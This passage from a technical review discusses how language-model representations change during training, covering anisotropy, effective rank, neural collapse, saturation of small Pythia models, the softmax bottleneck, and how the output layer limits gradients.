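An earlier study found a simpler trend. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, defined anisotropy as the share of the variance that lies along the first principal component:

anisotropy = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

The hidden states were centered first, so an offset common to all of them does not affect the anisotropy score. Cloud A, which is round, would score 0.001, and cloud B, which has one long axis, would score 0.9.

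Razzhigaev and colleagues measured this share at every layer on text from English Wikipedia. In decoders, which predict the next token, it formed a bell-shaped curve, low in the first and last layers and high in between. AIRI, the Moscow institute where several of the researchers work, describes the values in the middle layers as close to 1. The curves were much flatter for the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which read text in both directions. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, but the two dominant components in the middle layers of the newer Qwen3-8B fit the pattern. Massive activations could explain the bell shape, because an early layer adds them and the last layers cancel them, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

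In checkpoints of Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the anisotropy of the middle layers grew with training and then stabilized. Intrinsic dimension rose and later fell. Razzhigaev and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each hidden state and its two nearest neighbors. If the points locally fill a space of D dimensions, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ is μ^(−D). For example, the second neighbor is more than twice as far away as the first in a quarter of cases if D is 2, but in only about one case in a thousand if D is 10.

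The estimated intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and then declined for much of the run, while the models' performance kept improving. AIRI reports that it never exceeded 60, although the models' representations had between 1,024 and 4,096 coordinates. The six models included TinyLlama-1.1B, trained on 3 trillion tokens, and four sizes of Bloom, trained on 341 billion. The point at which the decline began showed no relation to the length of the learning-rate warmup, which ranged from 375 million to 4 billion tokens.

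### Why the two accounts look opposed

Both studies find that representations expand and then compress, and that the models keep improving during the compression. The pattern holds for models with several billion parameters and for the much longer training runs of OLMo-2. A gradual late fall in effective rank or intrinsic dimension is therefore a normal part of training, whereas the late change is abrupt in the small Pythia models that get worse.

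Razzhigaev and colleagues report that anisotropy only grows and then levels off, whereas Li and colleagues report a long phase in which the hidden states become less anisotropic. Part of this apparent conflict arises because the largest direction's share of the variance and the effective rank can rise together. Suppose that one direction has 30% of the variance and seven others have 10% each, which gives an effective rank of 7.2. If the first direction's share later rises to 40% and the other 60% spreads evenly over 60 directions, the effective rank becomes 22.9. Anisotropy has then increased as measured by the first direction's share, even though the effective rank has roughly tripled, which indicates less anisotropy.

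The choice of tokens probably also matters. Li and colleagues kept only the last token of each passage, which excludes the first token and its massive activations. Razzhigaev and colleagues pooled hidden states from running text, which may include some first tokens. First tokens create a dominant direction early in Pythia-410M's training, so an anisotropy measure that includes this direction can stay high regardless of how the other tokens' representations change.

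The early collapse that Li and colleagues found does not appear in the intrinsic dimension curves. This need not be a contradiction, because hidden states can concentrate along a few directions without lowering their intrinsic dimension. The two groups also discuss different events in relation to warmup. Li and colleagues place the end of the initial collapse at warmup, while Razzhigaev and colleagues looked at the later peak.

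### Neural collapse

The best-developed theory of late-training geometry comes from image classification. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier keeps training long after it has stopped making errors on its training set. The last-layer vectors of each class converge to their mean. Once centered, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Each row of the output matrix lines up with the mean of its class, and the classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean.

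With K classes, the cosine between any two centered class means is −1/(K − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. With three classes, the means point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each pair has a cosine of −0.5. With ten classes and d = 512, the centered representations of a fully collapsed classifier have an effective rank of only 9, but their variance is spread evenly across those nine dimensions.

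*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse and explains how next-token prediction, a classification task with one class per vocabulary entry, breaks all of them. There should be at most d + 1 classes, but vocabularies are far larger than d. The classes should be equally common, but token frequencies are very uneven. Similar inputs should have the same label, but the same context can precede different tokens. In TinyStories, the dataset used in the paper, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Finally, training should continue toward zero loss, but language models usually see their data only once or a few times.

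Hidden states that precede the same token cannot collapse completely, because the next token is more predictable in some contexts than in others. If the hidden state before every comma were the same, the model would have to give the comma the same probability each time.

Wu and Papyan looked for partial collapse in 230 small models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. With larger models and longer training, hidden states with the same next token appeared to cluster more tightly, and the nearest class mean agreed more often with the model's own prediction. The class means also spread more evenly over a sphere, though they could not reach equal angles with 29,233 tokens in at most 1,024 dimensions. They did not become better aligned with the rows of W. Most of these properties correlated with lower validation loss.

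The result on tighter clusters is less secure than the others. The usual measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divided by that squared distance twice, so multiplying every hidden state by 10 would make their value 100 times smaller without changing the geometry. The class means in their models grew longer with width and training, which could account for part of the tightening they reported. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) traces a false trend in an earlier version of his own work to Wu and Papyan's measure. With the usual measure, he found no consistent tightening with model size in GPT-2, Pythia or Qwen2.5.

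To separate the effect of collapse from that of model size, Wu and Papyan also trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the data. The evenness of the class means and agreement with the nearest class mean each explained 49% of the variation in validation loss. Within-class variability explained 19%, but its p-value of 0.0485 would not be significant after correcting for the seven properties they tested.

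Evenly spread class means are compatible with the late compression that Li and colleagues found. Every token in the vocabulary counts equally among the class means, while the variance of hidden states mostly reflects frequent tokens, so the class means can spread out as the hidden states compress.

### Semantic structure that appears and fades

Most long contexts occur only once in the training data, so each has a single correct next token. If training led to full neural collapse, contexts with different next tokens would all end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings.

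Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this with artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, an input combines an identification number with a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes, and the model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't encode that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. At epoch 30, the hidden states nonetheless clustered by shared color and shape. In some models, the correlation between how similar two hidden states were and how many attributes they shared came close to 1. By epoch 10,000, this structure had weakened, and the hidden states had moved toward eight equally distant groups. The largest models had both the clearest semantic structure early on and the most complete collapse later.

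Two more complex languages gave similar results, though the collapse was less complete. In one, where a word's position in a tree determined which label was possible, the narrowest models (d = 8 and d = 16) kept more of the semantic structure to the end.

Zhao and colleagues found the same sequence in a model without attention that adds up the embeddings of the input tokens and scales the sum to length 1. Inputs that share a token share part of their hidden state, so a gradient step on one also moves the hidden states of the others. The researchers prove that the first step favors semantic similarity under certain conditions on the starting weights, and that the collapsed arrangement has the lowest possible loss. Without the scaling, the semantic arrangement remained.

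These models were trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times. A language model is trained mostly on new text, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether its semantic structure would fade too.

Abrahao measured something close to this in real checkpoints. He grouped tokens into ten categories by their mean hidden states, then split the total variance into variance between categories, between tokens of the same category, and between contexts with the same next token. In 13 of 14 finished models, variance between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the total.

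In Pythia, the share between categories stayed at about 3% until step 16, rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps. It then fell to about 6% at some point between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it later recovered by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In Pythia-1B, it declined to 4.6% instead, and Abrahao has no explanation for this. In OLMo-2-1B, the share was 20% after about 1 billion tokens, 8% after 21 billion, 12% after 1.3 trillion and 11% after 4 trillion.

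The early peak falls within Pythia's learning-rate warmup, when Li and colleagues saw the hidden states collapse onto a few directions. Those directions may be the ones that separate broad categories of tokens, but nobody has yet compared the two sets of measurements. The later recovery differs from the results on artificial languages, where semantic structure kept fading. Abrahao describes validation loss as improving throughout, which conflicts with the saturation Godey and colleagues report in the smallest Pythia models.

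He also proves a lower limit on how far the hidden states within a category can collapse. To choose between tokens a and b, the output layer uses only the projection of h on wₐ − w_b, so if the context affects the choice, the hidden states must vary along that direction. For a category of two tokens,

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

where D is the total variance of the hidden states, q is the average probability of token a, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is the maximum length of wₐ − w_b. The limit is loose. In 286 pairs of tokens, the variance along wₐ − w_b was typically 21 times the minimum. It also allows the hidden states for each token to collapse to a point as long as the two points differ, so it does not explain why most of the variance lies between contexts with the same next token. The argument about commas does.

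### After pretraining

Post-training changes the geometry again. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model through the three stages of the public Tülu recipe. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and during direct preference optimization, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded for answers that pass a program's check.

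After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256. Li and colleagues interpret the lower effective rank as a narrower range of solutions. The evidence comes from one model and one training recipe, and the reward could have lowered the rank and narrowed the range of solutions independently.

Fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers gave a lower loss on similar data, but a higher loss on a different set of instructions, when it started from later pretraining checkpoints, which had a higher effective rank. A higher effective rank is therefore not always an advantage, even though the collapse at the start of training coincides with a model's worst predictions.

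## Small models that get worse late in training, and the softmax bottleneck

In models that keep improving, effective rank normally falls gradually late in training. In the smallest Pythia models, however, the loss starts to rise, and at about the same time the geometry of the last hidden states and of the unembedding matrix W changes abruptly. In their paper on saturation, Godey and colleagues attribute this to the softmax bottleneck, meaning that the hidden dimension d is too small for the variety of predictions that language requires. Later experiments have largely reproduced the decline in performance. The bottleneck could explain why small models stop improving, but it is a much weaker explanation of why they get worse.

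### How much the small models lose

Biderman and colleagues noticed when they released Pythia that its smaller models got worse late in training on Lambada, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Godey and colleagues measured the decline by computing the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens drawn at random from the training corpus. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose.

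They also asked how well the small models should have done, judging by the larger ones. For this they used a standard scaling law, which predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens T:

L(N, T) = A/N^α + B/T^β + E

"Why do small language models underperform?" (Godey et al., 2024) predicts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as A/N^α + B/D^β + E. It takes B = 410.7, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69 from Hoffmann et al. (2022), and fits A = 119.09 and α = 0.246 to the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters. For a model with 160 million parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.14, 0.25 and 1.69, so the predicted loss is 3.08. The small models' final checkpoints had losses 8% higher than predicted on average. For a predicted loss of 3.08, that is an increase of about 0.25, which raises perplexity by 28%.

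The best checkpoints fell short by only about 4%, and part of that gap is expected because they come from the middle of the run. Pythia's learning rate declines over the whole run, and the last part of such a schedule, when the rate is low, normally lowers the loss further. The final checkpoint is worse even though it went through that part.

The extrapolation is the weaker part of this evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their constants on different models and text, and most of the parameters in the smallest Pythia models are in the embedding and unembedding matrices, so a formula fitted to larger models may predict better performance than the small ones can reach. Neither problem affects the rise within a run, which is measured against the same model's earlier checkpoints.

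The 160-million-parameter model also got worse on standard tests:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lambada, perplexity | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| Lambada, accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| WikiText, perplexity | 30.5 | 33.4 |
| StoryCloze, accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ, accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |

Based on the Lambada perplexities, the final checkpoint assigns the correct word about a quarter less probability on geometric average. It still ranks that word first almost as often, so accuracy alone would understate the decline.

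These figures come from one training run per model size. To test the role of chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying the starting weights and data order. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of 143,000 at every size except 410 million, and it fell most in the smallest models. Saturation therefore recurs across training runs, although in some models it begins well before the end of training.

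### A jump in the last layer

Godey and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity in every layer of models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma families. Most layers had a clear common offset in both large and small models. In the last layer, the average was either close to zero or very high, depending on the model. Among the Pythia models, it was very high only in those with up to 160 million parameters.

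In checkpoints of those models, the offset and the decline roughly coincided. Average cosine similarity in the last layer rose abruptly at about the time loss on Wikipedia text began to rise. The loss then worsened quickly, and the models never fully recovered.

However, the loss rises in models up to 410 million parameters, while the last-layer cosine jumps only in models up to 160 million. If the rise at 410 million is real, a model can saturate without a large offset in its last layer, so the offset can't be the general cause of saturation. But the rise may be due to chance, since it was measured in one run on a fairly small sample of text. The ten runs by van der Wal and colleagues support this explanation, because accuracy at that size generally held up. Most of the evidence thus puts the limit for saturation between 160 and 410 million parameters, which in Pythia is also the step from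 d = 768 to d = 1,024.

A small hidden dimension doesn't always lead to a large offset in the last layer. Pythia-160M, the smallest GPT-2 and OPT-125M all have d = 768, but only the first two are strongly anisotropic in the last layer. GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public, so we don't know whether it also saturated.

### Spectral collapse of the unembedding matrix

For much of the run, the singular values of the small models' unembedding matrix W gradually become almost equal. W then stretches hidden states by nearly the same factor in every direction, and its effective rank is close to d. Later, within a short time, the largest singular value becomes far larger than the rest. This change, called spectral collapse, happens at roughly the same point in training as the rise in loss.

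Godey and colleagues track the process with singular entropy, which equals ln(d / effective rank). It falls toward 0 as the singular values even out, then jumps. Even a moderate jump can mean that one direction dominates W, because a single large singular value raises it only a little. For cloud B, in which one direction holds 90% of the variance, singular entropy is about 0.31.

In models with 410 million parameters or more, the singular values stayed more stable and showed no clear trend. The collapse thus appeared only in models below this size, as did the jump in the last-layer cosine.

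Elgaar and Amiri (2026) found the same pattern in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, where they trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens with the data in random order. In models up to 160 million parameters, singular entropy jumped late in training as loss got worse. When they sorted the same text samples by word frequency, by the age at which people typically learn the words, or by the variety of verbs, singular entropy stayed lower and did not jump. At 410 million parameters, the order made almost no difference.

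Sorting the samples also changes when the model sees each source. For example, sorting by frequency moves much of the computer code to the beginning. The experiment therefore can't show which property of the order matters, but it does show that models with the same design, hidden dimension and training samples can differ in whether they collapse.

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs in *PolyPythias* also failed, with sudden spikes in loss and poor final accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues liken them to the collapse that Godey and colleagues describe, but the failed runs are probably a different kind of instability. In those runs, the spread of singular values across the model's weights first grew, then shrank sharply as accuracy dropped, whereas in spectral collapse performance drops as the singular values of W move apart.

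Nobody has established what the dominant direction in a collapsed W represents. Godey and colleagues suspect that it tracks token frequency, but they did not test this. If they are right, the jump in the last-layer cosine may reflect an offset m in the hidden states along this frequency direction. Such an offset adds the same scores Wm in every context, so it would pull all predictions toward overall token frequencies. The dominant direction could also be harmless, because the singular values were computed without centering W. A mean row shared by all tokens would produce one large singular value but cancel in the softmax. Repeating the measurement on a centered W would distinguish the two cases.

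### Why the scores have a limited rank

The argument that connects these changes to the hidden dimension predates the dominance of transformers. It comes from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which studied recurrent networks with the same kind of output layer.

Let H be a table whose rows are the final hidden states of N contexts. The scores of all tokens in all contexts then form a matrix with N rows and V columns:

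S = HWᵀ

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce all its rows. Each row of S is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the coordinates of the hidden state as weights. The rank of S is therefore at most d, no matter how many contexts there are or how powerful the layers that compute H are.

Now let A be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with the same shape as S, and assume that every token has some chance of occurring in every context. The softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores of one context. The model's probabilities are therefore correct everywhere exactly when each row of S equals the matching row of A plus some constant. Adding constants to the rows changes the rank of a matrix by at most 1. It follows that if

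d < rank(A) − 1

then the model's probabilities are wrong in at least one context, whatever its weights.

The limit already appears with three tokens and three contexts. Suppose each context favors a different token with probability 0.8 and gives the other two 0.1 each. The matrix A has rank 3, and subtracting the mean from each row reduces this to 2, so the theorem rules out d = 1. When d = 1, each row of W is a single number, say −1, 0 and 1, and the hidden state is a number h that multiplies all three. A positive h favors the third token and a negative h favors the first. The second token's score always lies between the other two, so its probability never exceeds one third.

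With d = 2, the problem disappears. The rows of W can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, at distance 1 from the origin. A hidden state of length 1.39 that points to one corner gives scores of 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69. Their exponentials are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

The same pattern with 50,000 tokens would require 49,999 dimensions, but only if every probability has to be exact. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context. So the size of the bottleneck depends on how much the remaining probabilities matter and on what A looks like for real language.

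Yang and colleagues hypothesized that the matrix of true log probabilities has high rank, because small differences in context change which words are likely to come next. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in an article on international politics and unlikely in a textbook on American history. They could not measure the true probabilities, so they tested the hypothesis indirectly with a mixture of softmaxes, a model that computes several probability distributions for each context and averages them. The logarithm of this average is not a linear function of the hidden states, so the hidden dimension d no longer limits the rank of the model's log-probability matrix.

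On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities had rank 400 for an ordinary model with d = 400 and rank 9,981 for the mixture. Increasing the number of distributions in the mixture from 3 to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered test perplexity from 58.6 to 56.0. With 20 distributions, the rank stayed the same and perplexity rose slightly.

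The result is more convincing because of a control that averaged hidden states instead of probabilities. The control had the same number of parameters, but its rank was still limited by d, and it improved perplexity only to 57.6. The mixture also did not improve character-level prediction, where the vocabulary is too small for rank to be a constraint. All these models were recurrent networks with a few tens of millions of parameters, or at most about 120 million on the largest dataset, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about current transformers. The rank limit still applies to most transformers, because they use a single linear output layer.

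### What a low rank costs

The theorem shows that a small model must make some errors, but not whether they matter. Godey and colleagues tried three ways of estimating how much harm the errors do.

Their theoretical estimate uses the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which states how closely a matrix of limited rank can match a given one. Suppose a matrix W* has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and measure the distance between two matrices by the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Then the nearest matrix of rank d lies at a distance of

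√(σ²_{d+1} + σ²_{d+2} + …)

If a matrix has singular values of 4, 2 and 1, its best rank-2 approximation has an error of 1 in the Frobenius norm, and its best rank-1 approximation has an error of 2.24. The norm of the original matrix is 4.58, so the relative errors are 22% and 49%.

Godey and colleagues apply this to an imagined output layer W* that works on ideal hidden states with unlimited dimensions. They compare its loss with that of the best output layer of rank d on the same hidden states. As d approaches V,

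loss gap = O(√(Σ_{i>d} σᵢ²))

which means that the gap is at most some constant times the error in the approximation.

They warn that this bound can be loose, since the matrix nearest to W* need not be the one with the lowest loss. The bound also applies as d approaches V, but d is at most about 2% of V in the models that saturate. And because it is an upper limit on the loss gap, it doesn't show that there is any gap. Close to W*, the gap is probably much smaller than the bound suggests, because the loss is flat at its minimum and small errors should raise it only in proportion to their square.

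The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Godey and colleagues froze the transformer layers of several Pythia models and Llama-7B, then trained new output layers on their final hidden states. They built each output layer as a product of two matrices with inner dimension r, which limited its rank to at most r. They trained each one on about 150 million tokens, with a learning rate chosen for its rank. Performance began to drop noticeably when r fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

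The similar threshold across models is the best argument that the output layer itself requires a minimum number of dimensions. The threshold may overestimate that minimum, though, because the frozen hidden states came from models trained with all d directions available. A model with only 700 dimensions from the start could learn hidden states that use them better.

The loss also rose slowly as the rank was reduced. For Pythia-1B, performance started to suffer only at ranks where even the best approximation to the model's own W had a relative error above 0.6, meaning that the discarded singular values held more than a third of the sum of squares. An output layer can therefore be a poor approximation of the original and still predict nearly as well.

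The third estimate comes from text alone. The researchers counted which token followed each sequence of four tokens in IMDb reviews, WikiText and the Pile. This gave a matrix with one row of next-token probabilities per sequence. Approximating it with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the relative error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions, far more than the hidden dimension of any Pythia model.

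This estimate is weaker evidence about the required d than it seems, because the bottleneck limits the rank of the log-probabilities, while the experiment measured the rank of the probabilities themselves, which can be much higher. In a language where each context allows exactly one next token and every token occurs, the probability matrix has full rank V, but Godey and Artzi's result implies that a model with d = 2 could still match it arbitrarily closely. Real counts partly resemble this case, because many four-token sequences occur only once in a corpus and so have a single observed continuation.

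### A ceiling does not explain a decline

Together, the experiments make it plausible that an output layer with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions limits how well a model can predict. If so, a small model should level off at a higher loss than its other layers would allow. The best checkpoints do have a higher loss than the scaling law predicts, although the unfinished learning-rate schedule accounts for part of the gap.

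The softmax bottleneck alone cannot explain a rising loss, because the hidden dimension, and so the limit on the rank, is the same at every checkpoint. Pythia-160M (d = 768) had a Lambada perplexity of 24.6 at its best checkpoint, and further training raised it to 32.9. The bottleneck did not prevent the better solution, so the explanation has to include something that drives training away from it.

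Godey and colleagues ran no experiment that could have revealed such a process. They trained the rank-limited output layers on 150 million tokens, 0.05% of a Pythia run, and kept the layers below frozen. Their comparison across the Pythia family covers full runs, but there the number of layers and the learning rate change along with d. They report that the collapse of W, the jump in the last-layer cosine and the rise in loss roughly coincide, but they do not establish which comes first.

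Their claim is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. They describe saturation as a symptom of a limitation that may affect models with a small hidden dimension, and they say not every small model has to show it. Later results support this caution. Elgaar and Amiri's sorted runs had the same bottleneck but no late spectral jump, and Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that closely matches the smallest Pythia but does not saturate.

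The bottleneck might still cause the flattening that precedes the collapse. The singular values would be expected to be nearly uniform if W needed every direction it had, and some instability could then set in once no unused directions remain. This would connect the ceiling to the decline, but it is a conjecture. Testing it would require full-length runs that differ only in the rank of the output layer.

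### Slower convergence in small models

If the cause is the way training unfolds, its effects may also appear in layers other than the last. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) looked for such effects in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It examined how early in training the outputs that each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the hidden states resemble their final form.

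For this they used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X be the table of a layer's outputs at one checkpoint, with one row per token, and Y the table for the same tokens at the last checkpoint, both after centering. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no direction in one correlates with any direction in the other.

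After 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was about 0.8 for feed-forward layers and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest models. Early layers settled sooner than late ones at every size. The large model had a higher average mainly because more of its late layers also settled early.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues then measured the effective rank of the matrices that write these corrections into the hidden states, as a share of the available dimensions. This share stabilized early in the larger models but kept falling throughout training in the smaller ones, especially in the later layers, so W is not the only matrix that loses rank in small models. The gradients of these matrices also tended to cover a smaller share of the dimensions in small models, and that share fluctuated more.

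To link the two findings, they labeled each layer by whether it converged early and by whether its weights or gradients had a high effective rank. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the two labels across the layers of each model, where 1 means the labels always agree and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Layers | Attention, weights | Attention, gradients | Feed-forward, weights | Feed-forward, gradients |
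|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 160M | 12 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The perfect correlations for the smallest model come from only six layers. Depth could also produce the whole pattern, because early layers converge sooner anyway and the later layers of small models lose the most rank. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the relation as purely correlational and propose raising the effective rank directly to see whether layers then converge faster.

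Measuring convergence toward the last checkpoint has a more basic problem, which is that in the two smallest models this checkpoint comes after the collapse. If saturation changes a layer's outputs late in training, all earlier checkpoints will differ from the final one, even if the layer had been stable for a long time. Slow convergence could therefore be a result of saturation rather than a cause. The learning rate could also explain the slow convergence, since its peak was about six times as high for the 70-million-parameter model as for the largest one, which lets the weights move further.

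Comparing separate runs at the same step avoids relying on a degraded final checkpoint. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token between the predictions of models trained with different random seeds. The predictions start out uniform, quickly become more alike, then move sharply apart and slowly approach each other again. Larger models reconverge faster, and the smaller ones never do. Frequent tokens and function words converge faster and more reliably than rare tokens and content words, so the instability of small models is concentrated in the tokens with the fewest training examples.

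## Lost gradients, conflicting gradients and training settings

The softmax bottleneck can limit a small model's performance, but something else must make that performance decline. The collapse of the unembedding matrix W might cause the decline, if low rank itself harms predictions. The gradients might also be the cause, since every layer below W learns only from error signals passed back through W. Ordinary training settings, such as the batch size, are another possible cause.

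### Low rank without a decline

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether low rank is enough to cause saturation by training an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, under the same conditions. Pythia-14M is smaller than the eight original Pythia models, and its loss rises near the end of training as the effective rank of W drops sharply. The OLMo model's loss did not rise, and its effective rank did not collapse. According to the paper, the two architectures differ only in that Pythia computes the attention and feed-forward corrections of each block in parallel from the same input, while the OLMo model computes attention first and passes the result to the feed-forward network.

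They trained another 14-million-parameter OLMo model on only 8 billion tokens, in small batches of 32 sequences. Its effective rank fell much lower than the other OLMo model's, but the decline was gradual and the loss did not rise.

Low effective rank is therefore not sufficient for saturation, at least in a run of this length. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, the run took about 122,000 steps, close to Pythia's 143,000. But it used only about 1/37 as many tokens, so it could not reveal damage that takes hundreds of billions of tokens to build up.

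Kulkarni and colleagues also say that low rank is not necessary for saturation. To show this, they would need a model that gets worse while its effective rank stays high, and none of their models does. The closest example is Pythia-410M, whose loss rose in one run without a spectral collapse, but that rise may be due to chance.

Kulkarni and colleagues conjecture that parallel attention contributes to Pythia's decline. Their evidence is one OLMo run, and models from two codebases may differ in less visible ways, such as numerical precision. Parallel attention can't be the whole cause, because the larger Pythia models use it and do not saturate. They also found a much larger spectral norm (the largest singular value) in Pythia-14M than in their own models. They suggest limiting this norm during training but did not test the idea.

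### What training settings do to the rank of W

Kulkarni and colleagues made the 14-million-parameter comparison alongside their suite of 108 small models, which has 18 versions at each of six sizes. All the models have six layers, and d ranges from 64 to 768. The researchers varied one setting at a time where they could, and compared the effective rank of W with the loss on text from the Pile.

| Change | Effective rank of W | Loss |
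|---|---|---|
| Larger batches (32 to 512 sequences) | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay (0.01 to 0.5) | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; moderate decay helps larger ones |
| Final learning rate at 10% of the peak instead of 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
| More training tokens (8 to 128 billion) | Rises | Falls |

The last row does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. The researchers used larger batches for the runs with more data to keep the number of steps constant, and larger batches raise the effective rank on their own.

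They attribute the effect of batch size to token frequency. In a small batch, a few common tokens dominate the gradient and repeatedly push the rows of W in similar directions, while the gradients from rare tokens are sparse and inconsistent. A large batch averages over more tokens. Weight decay keeps any one direction from growing without limit. Both effects are strongest in the smallest models, where losing half of the 64 dimensions leaves only 32, compared with 384 at d = 768.

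The settings that raise the effective rank sometimes lower the loss and sometimes raise it. Models with 28 million parameters and almost the same loss had effective ranks anywhere from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Across all 108 models, Kulkarni and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.70 between effective rank and loss, but it shrank to −0.13 in one of their tables and −0.26 in another when they controlled for the training settings. Most of the original correlation therefore comes from settings and model sizes that affect both quantities, so it isn't strong evidence that a high rank helps.

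This conclusion is best supported for the smallest models. At 75 million parameters, the largest size in the suite, the correlation was still −0.48 after the same controls, and it was the only one within a single size that remained statistically significant. With 18 models per size and four or five control variables, neither the correlation at 75 million parameters nor its absence at the other sizes is well established. Rank could therefore still matter more in larger models.

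Very low rank did coincide with worse predictions after quantization, which stores a finished model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The 4-million-parameter models with the weakest weight decay had extremely low effective ranks and predicted well before quantization, but much worse afterwards. Weak weight decay also lets weights elsewhere in the network grow, which could make rounding errors more harmful whatever the rank of W. Across the whole suite, the correlation between effective rank and loss after quantization was only −0.21 once the researchers controlled for the settings.

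When Kulkarni and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on program code, those with weak weight decay and the lowest ranks tended to do best on the kind of text they were first trained on. Low-rank models can therefore be fragile or resilient, depending on what is done to them next.

All these results are observational, because the researchers changed the settings and let the rank vary as a result. Isolating the effect of rank requires setting it directly.

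### What the output layer removes from the gradient

Godey and Artzi set the rank directly, but to look for a different kind of harm. They start from the proof that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. The rows of W can be V different points on a circle of radius 1, and the hidden state can point at the row of the most likely token. As the hidden state's length grows from 0 to infinity, that token's probability rises continuously from 1/V to 1, so some length gives the correct probability.

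This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training can reach them. With 50,000 evenly spaced points on the circle, the hidden state would need a length of over 100 million for the right token's score to exceed its neighbors' by 1. Godey and Artzi therefore propose that a small d causes harm mainly by interfering with training.

The gradient on the scores is the error p − y, a list of V numbers, but the layers below W receive only

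∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

which has d numbers. Any part of p − y at right angles to all the columns of W disappears in this multiplication.

The three-token example from the beginning shows the effect. The rows of W were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the probabilities were 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the first token occurred. The error p − y is (−0.28, 0.27, 0.01), so training should raise the first score, lower the second by about as much and leave the third almost unchanged. But changing h can only change the scores along the columns of W, which are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). The combination of these columns closest to the error is (−0.15, 0.27, 0.15). Only half of the correction to the first score remains, and the third score is lowered about eleven times as much as it should be.

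The same limit applies to the scores of many contexts together. If H is the table of hidden states, a small training step changes the score matrix HWᵀ by

ΔH Wᵀ + H ΔWᵀ

Each term has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d. Godey and Artzi prove that the score gradient has a rank close to V under conditions that natural text should meet, and their measurements on Pythia agree. So no step can follow the score gradient exactly. Output layers such as the mixture of softmaxes give log-probabilities of higher rank, but they don't remove this limit, because their gradients also pass back through d numbers.

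### How much of the loss matters

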